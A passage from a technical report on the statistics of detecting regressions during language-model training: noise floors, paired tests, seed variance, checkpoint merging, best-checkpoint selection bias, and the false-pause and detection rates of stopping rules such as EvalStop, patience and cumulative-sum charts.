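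The problem also affects paired comparisons. Suppose step 450 fails five questions that step 400 solved and gains none, with one answer per question. The approximate formula divides the net loss by the square root of the number of questions that changed, giving z = 5/√5 ≈ 2.2, which looks significant. The exact sign test gives a p-value of 6.25%, the probability that five fair coin flips all land the same way, which misses the 5% threshold. On any benchmark where each checkpoint answers each question once, the smallest change that this test can find significant is six questions, all in the same direction, which is a 20-point drop on AIME. The drop from 16 to 14 correct answers in the example at the start of this report, with five questions lost and three gained, has a p-value of 0.73.

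Many teams use the *bootstrap*, which draws questions from the benchmark at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between checkpoints, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these differences is the standard error. To keep the comparison paired, each draw must include both checkpoints' answers to the chosen question. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the approximate sign test and the variance formula give essentially the same answer, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The bootstrap doesn't fix the small-sample problem, because if all 30 answers in a sample are correct, every resample will also be all correct.

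The noise a bootstrap captures depends on what it resamples. Hochlehnert and colleagues resampled whole runs on a fixed set of questions, so their spread contains only prediction noise. Resampling questions includes data noise as well.

*Clustered* standard errors account for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may fail all of them, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller's method adds the products of deviations within each group to the variance. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. In a checkpoint comparison, the correction applies to the question-level differences, though Wang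 did not use it. It might matter for agent benchmarks that take many tasks from the same software project, since one lost skill could affect them all.

Hariri and colleagues offer a Bayesian method that starts each question with a uniform prior, which treats every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After c correct answers out of K, the estimated chance is (c + 1)/(K + 2). The method averages these estimates over the questions and combines their uncertainties into a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the prior. It can also handle categories such as "correct", "wrong" and "unreadable", which suits a team that tracks format validity.

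When all models have the same number of answers per question, the method ranks them exactly as avg@k does and adds only an interval. That interval always has some width, but it describes the average over these particular questions, so it leaves out data noise. The interval Bowyer and colleagues recommend, as Hariri and colleagues describe it, can instead be calculated with each question as one data point. For 30 correct answers out of 30, a uniform prior on the overall score gives an interval from 89% to 99.9%, which allows for the choice of questions.

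The uniform prior also fits reasoning benchmarks poorly, because a model solves most questions either nearly always or nearly never. For the invented checkpoint with one answer per question, the method implies a standard error of 12.9 points on the raw score, while the true prediction noise is 5.3 points. With ten answers per question, the two are about 2.2 and 1.7 points, and with 64 they are nearly equal. The method would therefore miss many real drops when there are few answers per question.

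Two of Hariri and colleagues' suggestions are risky for monitoring a training run. The first is to declare a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. For 95% intervals of equal width, this requires a z of 2.8, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.6% but misses more regressions. They also describe calculating z for the difference itself, which is better. The second risky suggestion is to use an older model's results as the prior for a newer version. In their simulations, this improved rankings when there were few new answers, but too much old data made rankings worse. In a checkpoint comparison, it would pull the new score towards the old one and hide a drop.

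The paired standard error, calculated from each question's average over several answers, is the best choice for most checkpoint comparisons. With 30 questions, Student's t-distribution raises the multiplier only slightly, from 1.96 to 2.05. If there is only one answer per question, the exact sign test is the better choice.

### Measuring the noise floor first

A noise floor is the smallest difference between two scores that chance alone would rarely produce. A team can measure it before training starts by testing one checkpoint several times. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the 95% threshold for the difference between two single runs is

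noise floor = 1.96 × σ × √2

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, estimated the noise floor for a visual benchmark on which models count objects in 1,586 images. Before comparing anything, they ran six models under three kinds of prompt, three times each. The pooled standard deviation was 0.70 points, which gave a floor of 1.93 points. They describe any smaller difference as flat.

The 18 sets of repeats were pooled because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The standard deviations of the individual sets ranged from 0.04 to 1.26 points. If the lowest were accurate, a difference of 0.11 points, or less than two images, would be meaningful. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six times it. For the pooled estimate, the interval extends from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the measured value.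 Pooling assumes that the noise is similar across the sets, which may not be quite true here because one model, Kimi K3, had the two highest values.

A team with one checkpoint has little data to pool, but it can estimate noise much more precisely from a few repeated runs by using question-level results. It calculates the variance of the scores on each question across runs, averages these variances, and divides by the number of questions. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, Wang found that this noise estimate had a variance about 500 times smaller than one based on the five overall scores. The advantage is smaller, but still large, when the questions differ in difficulty.

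The same results can provide D_diff after one correction. Two checkpoints that are equally good on every question will still have different averages over five answers by luck, and a simple calculation would count that difference as data noise. The team therefore has to subtract the leftover prediction noise, (P_A + P_B)/K, from the variance of the observed question-level differences. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, skipping this step left an error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

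A floor measured this way applies only to the conditions the team measured it under. The *DecoyCount* floor covers variation between samples but, as its developers note, not differences in implementation. It is also for single runs only. For the three-run averages they used in their main results, the threshold is about 1.1 points. Noise changes with the score, so a floor measured at 20% on AIME is too low once the model reaches 50%, and the team should recalculate it from the latest checkpoint's answers.

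Fixing the floor in advance stops the team from choosing a threshold after seeing a drop, when people who want the run to continue will tend to favour a high one. But the 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single planned comparison, and a run with dozens of evaluations has many chances to cross the threshold by luck.

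## Do neighbouring checkpoints and repeated training runs differ by more than test noise?

Training is partly random, so checkpoints would score differently even on a perfect test. How much this matters depends on what the team wants to know after a low score at step 450.

| Question | Variation that can mislead the team | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Is step 450 worse than step 400? | Sampling of answers, choice of questions | More answers, more questions, paired comparison |
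| Is the run getting worse? | The same, plus short-lived fluctuation between checkpoints | Testing more checkpoints and fitting a trend |
| Is the training recipe at fault? | All of these, plus differences between training runs | More training runs |

Step 400 and step 450 of one run share a training seed and most of their history, so the spread between runs with different seeds is of very little use in judging which of the two is better. That spread matters a great deal if the team wants to attribute a difference in scores to the learning rate or the training data.

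Suppose a team trains n runs with one recipe, tests m checkpoints in each and samples K answers per question. Leaving out data noise, and treating the sources as independent,

standard error of the recipe's score = √(T/n + C/(nm) + E/(nmK))

T is the variance between training runs, C is the variance from short-lived fluctuation between checkpoints, and E is the prediction variance of a score with one answer per question. If the corresponding standard deviations are 2, 1 and 4.8 points (invented values), the score of one checkpoint from one run has a standard error of 2.3 points at 64 answers per question, and more answers cannot bring it below 2.2. Spreading the same number of answers over four runs, with 16 per question in each, lowers the standard error to 1.3 points but requires training four models.

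### How much repeated training runs differ

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. After building several training sets to try to improve accuracy, they retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. The seed set the data order and the starting values of the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. They tested each model with greedy decoding on 1,000 Greek questions and averaged its scores on mathematics, commonsense and logic.

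| Training seed | Average score | Logic score | Responses without the required answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than any difference they had measured between training sets or recipes, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Test noise is unlikely to explain the gap. They estimated the sampling error of a test this size at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, well below the 4.4-point standard deviation across the three runs.

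The difference between seeds 42 and 43 was real but came mostly from the logic score, which accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost. The researchers trace swings on the logic questions to a change in the model's default answer. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. The model answered "unknown" instead, and its results on the other statements did not change. A team looking only at the average might have concluded that the model had become worse at reasoning in general.

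Format validity varied even more than accuracy. With seed 43, 41% of responses lacked the answer line, and a team that had trained only with that seed might have blamed its data. These runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, but reinforcement learning can vary in the same way. In the hash-mark experiment described earlier, one of five runs kept a format that the other four lost.

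Other measures varied less. All three Greek models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The steady length is better evidence that some behaviour depends little on the seed, because the language measure was already at its maximum.

### Why another study found almost no difference

Gkountouras and colleagues also trained one model three times, and got scores of 76.4%, 75.7% and 75.8% on the 83 AMC questions. They report a standard deviation of 0.3 points, though the usual formula for a small sample gives 0.4. Both are smaller than the 0.6 points by which scores varied when they retested fixed checkpoints on the same questions, so training randomness had no detectable effect on this score.

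On AIME'24, four training runs with identical settings scored 44.6%, 46.0%, 46.2% and 42.6%, a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Retesting fixed checkpoints gave a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If both estimates are accurate, differences in training contribute a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. But with so few runs, chance alone would produce a ratio this large between the two measured standard deviations about one time in ten.

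Several features of the two experiments probably contribute to the contrast:

- Length of training. The AMC runs took about a dozen optimizer steps. One pass through the Greek reasoning data takes more than 1,800, so the runs had much longer to drift apart.
- The training target. Gkountouras and colleagues trained the model on its own majority answers to the same 83 questions that they used for the test. A frozen copy of the starting model guided every run, which pulled them all towards a similar result.
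- The test. The AMC scores average 32 answers per question. The Greek study used one greedy answer, and its logic score was sensitive to a change in one default response.
- The model. The Greek model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether this makes the outcome more sensitive to the seed.

Luck is another possible explanation. If each run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, as the Greek results might suggest, three runs would all go well about 30% of the time. Three good runs are therefore weak evidence that a recipe never fails, and a single collapse in three runs gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

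The size of the spread is equally uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. They calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% probability would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and that detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. For the 6.3-point effect, their formula gives 3 runs at the low end of the interval and about 400 at the high end.

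One of their recipe effects did hold up. Across 15 separately trained models, recipes that added a second phase of training on ordinary, non-reasoning responses scored 6.9 points lower (p = 0.0008). This drop is smaller than the gap between the best and worst seeds, but averaging over many runs can make an effect detectable when comparing a single pair of runs could not.

### Repeated runs of reinforcement learning

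Published repeats of larger reinforcement learning runs are rare. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a study of training data for agents, compares three nearly identical runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained on 24 GPUs. Average scores differed by about 1.6 points on tasks similar to the training tasks and about 2.0 points on others. The researchers exported checkpoints from different steps, and one run used a different learning rate, so the seed alone does not account for these differences.

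On individual benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks, the scores varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, which the researchers attributed mostly to evaluation noise. That seems right, because at a success rate of 30%, the halved-variance formula gives standard deviations of about 3 to 5 points for single tests of this size. The three runs show no sign of a seed effect as large as the Greek one, although an occasional collapse could easily fail to appear in only three runs.

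Repeating a large run is usually too expensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used up to 16,000 GPU-hours for a single comparison run and 100,000 for their longest run. A team that suspects its recipe caused a score drop after step 400 could instead retrain the next 50 steps from that checkpoint several times, with new seeds. In the DeepSeek recipe, each branch generates 25,600 training answers, about 13 times as many as an AIME test with 64 answers per question. If the score drops again in every branch, bad luck with the data order or the sampled answers is an unlikely explanation. If it drops in only one, changing the recipe is probably premature. This test provides little evidence about faults that built up before step 400, because all the branches inherit them.

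### How neighbouring checkpoints fluctuate

Each training update is based on a small, random batch of questions and answers, so one update may push the model too far in some direction and a later one may correct this. A checkpoint saved in between can be truly worse than both its neighbours, even though nothing is wrong with the run.

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group's Ling Team, separates this parameter instability from evaluation instability, the noise in testing fixed weights. Its experiments concern pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and do not show that the same results hold for reinforcement learning.

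To reduce parameter instability, they merge checkpoints by averaging each weight over the last N saved copies, then test the resulting model. If each copy equals a smoothly changing set of weights plus independent noise, merging divides the variance of that noise by N. Independence is doubtful, because every checkpoint starts from the one before it. If the noise in any two copies had a correlation of 0.5, merging four would leave 62.5% of the variance instead of 25%.

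The team used pass@k to address evaluation instability. They measured how steadily scores rose during training with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of checkpoints. It is 1 if the later checkpoint always scores higher and near 0 if the order looks random. The table shows τ for a long run in which they saved a checkpoint every 50 billion tokens.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
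| Single checkpoint, pass@1 | 0.863 | 0.788 | 0.378 | 0.579 |
| Five merged, pass@1 | 0.910 | 0.874 | 0.310 | 0.839 |
| Single checkpoint, pass@16 | 0.871 | 0.850 | 0.374 | 0.794 |
| Five merged, pass@16 | 0.926 | 0.895 | 0.631 | 0.778 |

Merging alone made progress look steadier on three of the four benchmarks and slightly less steady on HumanEval. In a separate test on 14 benchmarks, merging four checkpoints raised τ on 13 of them, by 0.01 to 0.51. Merging more checkpoints did not always raise τ further. On RACE, a reading test, τ rose from 0.237 to 0.745 with four merged checkpoints but only to 0.479 with twelve.

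The case for pass@k is weaker. Wang and colleagues derive an approximate variance for the pass@k score of a question that the model solves with probability p, estimated from n answers:

k²(1 − p)^(2(k−1)) × p(1 − p)/n

They compare this with the variance of a single answer, p(1 − p), but the fairer comparison is with the variance of the average of the same n answers, p(1 − p)/n. Pass@16 is steadier than that average only if p is above about 17%, so it is noisier on hard questions, like the pass@8 scores discussed earlier. Its steadiness on easier questions does not help a team detect a regression, because for small changes in p, pass@k shrinks or magnifies a real drop by the same factor as the noise.

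Merging also has drawbacks for a team that is watching for failures:

- It delays detection. If the model breaks just before step 450, three of the four merged copies are still healthy.
- A merged model is a different model. It often performs better than its parts, so the team should compare merged checkpoints only with other merged checkpoints.
- Consecutive merged models overlap. With a checkpoint every 50 steps and a window of four, the merged models for steps 400 and 450 share three copies. Their weights differ by only a quarter of the difference between step 450 and step 250. Windows that do not overlap give a clearer comparison.

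To find out whether its checkpoints fluctuate enough for merging to be worthwhile, a team can fit a smooth trend to their scores, measure the variance around it and subtract the variance expected from sampling. If checkpoints tested with 64 answers per question have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the trend, and sampling alone would produce one of 0.6, then the changing weights account for a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (√(1.5² − 0.6²)). More answers per question would hardly reduce the total.

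### Is the run getting worse?

A slow decline is almost invisible in a comparison of neighbours. If a run loses one point per evaluation and each score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the difference between two consecutive scores has a standard error of 6.8 points. A straight line fitted to all the scores does much better. For m evenly spaced evaluations with independent noise of standard deviation σ,

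standard error of the slope = σ / √(m(m² − 1)/12)

With ten evaluations, this is 0.53 points per evaluation, so a loss of one point per evaluation gives an expected z of 1.9. With 15 evaluations, the expected z rises to 3.5. σ should include both sampling noise and the fluctuation between checkpoints. Averaging over consecutive checkpoints, as Wang did with the SWE-bench curves, uses the same idea.

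A straight line fits a short stretch of training but not a whole run, because progress usually slows. Khatri and colleagues instead fit an S-shaped curve to the held-out score R as a function of the compute used, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The fits leave out the earliest part of training because including it made them less stable. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores up to 100,000.

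This worked partly because each test was large. Every 100 steps, they sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out questions. The halved-variance formula puts the resulting prediction noise at about 0.3 points at most. At their standard batch size of 768 answers per step, these tests add about 21% to the number of answers generated.

When B is positive and the ceiling is above the starting score, the curve always rises. It describes how a healthy run should continue, so several scores in a row below it suggest that something has changed. One low score followed by a return to the curve is more likely to be noise or a brief fluctuation. However, the held-out questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so a good fit would not rule out a loss of ability on other tasks.

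Late in a training run, the score curve is almost flat, so two neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same expected score, and the newer one will score lower about half the time.

### Why the best score so far is a misleading reference

Teams often compare a new checkpoint with the best one so far, partly because they would go back to that one. This comparison is biased against the new checkpoint, because a checkpoint is more likely to become the reference if noise raised its score.

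Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true score of 30% on AIME, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best measured score will average about 37.4%, which is 7.4 points too high. An eleventh checkpoint with the same true score will score below that best ten times out of eleven, by more than two AIME questions on average.

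The next table shows how far the best score lies above the true value, on average, when all the checkpoints are equally good.

| Checkpoints tested | One answer per question | Ten answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

The bias grows as testing continues. On a flat stretch of training, the average gap between new scores and the record widens from 5.6 points after five tests to 10.8 after fifty, which can look like a gradual decline. The bias is smaller in a run that is still improving quickly, because older scores are soon too low to be the record.

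Verma (2026) describes such a case in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (chapter 37, starting on p. 149). Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent and initially chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. At step 750, the best version scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on NQ, two sets of factual questions. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower.

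Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score can explain drops of this size. With 36 questions, the standard error is about 8 points, so the two peaks were 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors above the later scores. If seven checkpoints were equally good, the highest of their scores would average about 1.35 standard errors above their true score. On the larger test, some neighbouring checkpoints changed order, but the version of the agent that had scored best still did.

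Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of the same version averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling noise is far too small to explain that gap. Verma lists possible differences in the data split, tool description, answer extraction, checkpoint and state of the search system.

Verma advises choosing the test size based on the gap the team needs to detect, and considers 500 questions, with a margin of ±4.4 points, enough for a 5-point gap. That margin applies to the difference between two checkpoints only in a paired comparison, and even then a real 5-point gap would reach significance only about 60% of the time.

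Checkpoint selection also affects published comparisons of training methods. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, tested its models every 20 steps and reported each at its best checkpoint. The researchers also recalculated the results with other selection rules. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark gave scores 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than using a fixed amount of training. For one 7B model, two methods scored 23.3% and 22.2% at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed point. Some of the gain from choosing the best checkpoint may be real, since a model can get worse after its peak, but the 1.1-point lead between the two methods depended on the selection rule.

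### Does picking the best checkpoint help at all?

In supervised fine-tuning, the benefit of choosing among checkpoints seems to be small. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied 75 training runs on mathematics and commonsense questions, most with 10 or 11 saved checkpoints. The typical gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, which seems to leave plenty of room to gain from a good choice.

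They split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.34. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from picking a checkpoint that happened to do well on the questions used to choose it.

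A larger validation set did not clearly solve the problem. In 60 of the mathematics runs, the researchers chose checkpoints using about 300 separate questions. This scored 0.32 points higher than choosing with 32 questions, but only 0.01 points higher than keeping the final checkpoint, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Selection could therefore help or hurt slightly, but a large average benefit is unlikely. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, a common alternative, scored 0.70 points lower than keeping the final checkpoint.

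These were short supervised fine-tuning runs of at most 756 steps, with no reward for the model to exploit. Reinforcement learning can leave the final checkpoint far worse than an earlier one, as in the "python" case, and going back to the earlier checkpoint is then clearly right. But a higher score at an earlier step is weak evidence of such damage when that score is the highest of many.

Before rolling back, the team should retest the old favourite and the new checkpoint, and exclude from the comparison the score that made the old one the favourite. Chang and colleagues' split test shows why new questions are better for retesting than new answers to the old questions. If the team has no spare questions, it can choose the reference in advance, such as the average of the five evaluations before the latest one. That average will lag behind an improving run, but running more tests does not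 in itself make it harder to match.

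## How often would a pause rule stop a healthy run or miss a failing one?

Suppose a team tests each new checkpoint on the 30 AIME questions, with one answer per question, and pauses the run when the score is at least 5 points below a fixed baseline. The baseline comes from so many answers that its error is negligible. Suppose also that the model's ability has not changed and that its scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, as in the repeated tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B described earlier.

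If the scores follow a normal distribution, each check has about a 15% chance of a false pause, which happens when a score lands at least 5/4.8, or 1.04, standard deviations below the baseline. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false pause is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Each check would also miss a real 5-point fall half the time, because the model's average score would then lie exactly at the threshold.

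With 16 answers per question, the standard deviation drops to 1.2 points, and the team can halve the threshold to 2.5 points. The table shows this rule and some alternatives.

| Answers per question | Threshold (points) | False pause per check | False pause in ten checks | Detection of a 5-point fall per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 11 | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| 4 | 5 | 2% | 17% | 50% |
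| 16 | 2.5 | 2% | 17% | 98% |
| 16 | 3.5 | 0.2% | 2% | 89% |

The normal approximation is rough for one answer per question, because the possible scores are 3.3 points apart. The first rule's false-pause rate can be from about 8% to 24%, depending on where the threshold falls between two possible scores. With 16 answers per question, the possible scores are only 0.2 points apart, and the approximation is much better. The table also leaves out data noise, so it applies only to the model's ability on these 30 questions.

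A noisier baseline makes false pauses more common. The 15% rate rises to 17% if the team uses the average of the last five single-answer scores as the baseline, and to 23% if it uses only the previous score. Using the best score so far raises the rate further, because that score is usually too high by chance.

### Several metrics at once

Most teams watch more than one held-out metric, and each one adds a chance of a false pause. The next table compares ways of combining five metrics, assuming their noise is independent and each is measured as precisely as AIME with 16 answers per question.

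| The team pauses when | False pause per check | False pause in ten checks | Detects a 5-point fall in one metric | Detects a 5-point fall in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any metric is down 2.5 points | 9% | 61% | 98% | over 99% |
| Any metric is down 3.2 points | 2% | 17% | 93% | over 99% |
| At least two are down 2.5 points | 0.3% | 3% | 7% | over 99% |
| All five are down 2.5 points | almost never | almost never | almost never | 91% |

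Requiring two metrics to agree works well if a fault damages every ability. But reinforcement learning can damage only one, as when Chang and colleagues' model lost the hash-mark format, and the rule would miss such a loss 93% of the time. Raising the threshold for each metric is a better way to limit false pauses, since raising it from 2.5 to 3.2 points lowers the detection rate by only 5 percentage points.

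Real metrics are rarely independent. If the team calculates accuracy and format validity from the same responses, a few extra truncated responses will lower both, so the second drop adds little evidence that the run is failing. For such pairs, the false-pause rate of an "any metric" rule is lower than in the table, and that of an "at least two" rule is higher.

The same adjustment works for repeated checks. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses it to certify good checkpoints, testing each frozen checkpoint separately and dividing the allowed error probability among the checks, either equally or with a larger share for later checkpoints. To keep the chance of a false pause below 5% over ten checks, a team can allow 0.5% per check. With 16 answers per question, that requires a threshold of 3.1 points, and a check detects a 5-point fall 94% of the time. Over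 40 checks, the threshold rises to 3.6 points and the detection rate drops to 87%.

### Two declines in a row

EvalStop, a rule by Zhang and colleagues, stops a run when the held-out score falls from one evaluation to the next twice in a row, however small the declines.

The simulation involved no real training. Its main workload had 200 fine-tuning jobs sharing 64 GPUs, and 80% of the jobs were reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. In about 60% of those reinforcement learning runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the rest, it rose until the end, apart from noise. The simulator tested each run after every 15% of its training, giving six readings before the end.

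In the next table, precision is the share of stopped runs that were failing, and recall is the share of failing runs that the rule stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Reported false-positive rate | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every run halfway | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
| Stop every run at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |
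| Stop after two declines (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |

EvalStop is clearly the best detector of the four, but it saves only a tenth of the planned compute. The peak comes late and the rule needs two more readings after it, so little of the run is left to cancel. Training loss is a poor signal because it levels off at a similar point in healthy and failing runs.

The false-positive rates are probably too low. A rule that stops every reinforcement learning run should have a false-positive rate of 100% among healthy runs, but the table lists 64.5%. The published numbers fit if the denominator also includes other kinds of fine-tuning job, which these rules don't stop. EvalStop's rate among healthy reinforcement learning runs would then be 1.5/64.5, or about 2.3%. That is one run in 43, compared with the one in 70 that Zhang and colleagues report.

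Precision also depends on the share of runs that fail, although the researchers attribute EvalStop's precision to the quality of its detection. When they reduced the share of failing runs from 60% to 20%, precision fell from 98% to 89%. If 2% of runs failed and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 40%, so most stopped runs would be healthy.

The number of declines required before the rule stops a job greatly affects how many jobs it stops. The rule stopped 127 jobs after one decline (a figure caption gives 160), 93 after two, 57 after three, 2 after four and none after five. About 91 runs in this workload were failing, so the one-decline rule must have stopped more than half of the healthy runs, and the three-decline rule missed over a third of the failing ones.

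Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise in the held-out scores. The last column of the next table applies the correction described above.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | Reported false-positive rate | Healthy reinforcement learning runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% | 11% |
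| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% | 18% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% | 22% |

One AIME run has a standard deviation of about 0.05, or 5 points. At that noise level, the rule still catches most of the simulated failures, but those are drops of 10 to 30 points. The simulation does not show how well the rule would detect a 5-point drop.

### What the rule does on a plateau

All the healthy runs in the simulation keep improving, but real runs often level off. On a flat run with independent noise, three consecutive scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders, only one of which is a double decline, so its probability is 1/6. Among six readings, 371 of the 720 possible orders contain at least one double decline, so EvalStop would stop a flat run 52% of the time. With ten readings, the figure is 77%.

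This calculation does not depend on the size of the noise. Sampling 64 answers per question instead of one makes the declines much smaller but does not make them rarer. Ties are the only exception, because an equal score resets the counter.

More frequent testing can save more compute, but it also makes false alarms more likely. In the simulation, testing every 5% of the run instead of every 15% raised the compute saved from 10% to 24%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent evaluation can save more compute than it uses. On a flat run, however, twenty readings contain two declines in a row 97% of the time.

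Requiring three declines lowers the chance of pausing a flat run to 11% with six readings and 23% with ten, but it also reduces recall, as seen in the simulation.

The rule can also miss a sudden drop. Suppose a rising run loses 10 points in one interval and then stays level. The drop counts as one decline, but the next score is as likely to rise as fall, and a rise resets the counter to zero. A rule that measures the distance from a baseline avoids this weakness.

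Stopping a run that has plateaued does less harm than stopping one that is still improving, and a team may want to end a plateaued run anyway to save compute. But the team should not treat the double decline as evidence of a fault, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint because of it.

### Patience and proxy signals

*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, reports that reinforcement learning practitioners often use fixed training budgets, thresholds on a moving average, or task-specific cues. In supervised learning, a common choice is patience, which stops training after a set number of tests without a new high in the validation score.

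Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, compared patience with a proxy signal on real training runs. They ran six methods for 15 rounds each, with a 4-billion-parameter model training on data it generated itself. In every run, accuracy on mathematics problems rose and then fell.

Their proxy signal needs no held-out questions. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's data and measure how much harder the next round's data is for it to predict. They stop training if the difference stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds, because the new data then adds little information.

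| Rule | Average round chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train for all 15 rounds | 15.0 | 39.01% |
| Stop on the proxy signal | 6.3 | 46.32% |
| Stop after two rounds without a new best, keep the best | 7.7 | 47.01% |
| Choose the best checkpoint in hindsight | 7.7 | 47.15% |

Patience did slightly better than the proxy and came within 0.14 points of the best possible choice. The proxy stopped up to three rounds before the peak. The proxy also depends on the task staying the same. When the researchers switched from mathematics to programming partway through a run and kept the old small model, the proxy's alarm came two rounds after the peak instead of one round before it.

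These runs all failed, so they show what stopping can save but not how often a rule would pause a healthy run. Patience has a high false-pause rate. On a flat run, the nth score is a new best with probability 1/n, and there is an 89% chance that two scores in a row fail to set a new best within the first six readings. Like EvalStop, patience uses only the order of the scores, so better measurement does not lower that rate.

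*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) gives fuller counts, although for simulated robots instead of language models. The researchers scored each rule by the training steps saved by aborting failing runs minus those lost by aborting healthy ones. On a walking task, a rule based on early growth in the model's value estimates made 22 correct and 6 false aborts, missed 9 failures and saved a net 444,000 steps or so. A rule that aborted runs with below-median returns made 16 correct and 16 false aborts, missed 15 failures and lost a net 588,000 steps or so. Early returns mostly showed which runs were learning slowly, and those were not the runs that failed.

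A proxy close to the mechanism of a failure can be more useful than a performance score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. The stopped model did better in comparisons judged by GPT-4 than one trained with a standard penalty on drift from the starting model. These comparisons can't show how often the detector would stop a healthy run, and a proxy for one kind of failure may miss others.

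### Adding up small shortfalls

A cumulative-sum chart, a tool from industrial quality control, combines evidence from successive checks. The team subtracts each score from the baseline, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + baseline − score − allowance)

The team pauses when the total exceeds a limit. The allowance is usually half the fall the team wants to detect, so it is 2.5 points for a 5-point fall.

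Suppose the baseline is 40%, the limit is 10.5 points, and five checkpoints score 36.7%, 40.0%, 33.3%, 33.3% and 33.3%. The running total after each checkpoint is 0.8, 0, 4.2, 8.3 and 12.5. The last total triggers a pause, even though no score was more than 6.7 points below the baseline.

The usual measure of such charts is the average time to a false alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), for example, describes a monthly test for loan-risk models that averages at least 20 months to a false alarm at an error level of 5%. The next table gives this average for checkpoint tests on AIME. The figures for the cumulative sum come from a standard approximation, and all of them assume a known baseline and independent scores.

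| Rule | Answers per question | Average checks before a false pause | Average checks to detect a lasting 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score at least 5 points down | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| One score at least 10 points down | 1 | 54 | 6.7 |
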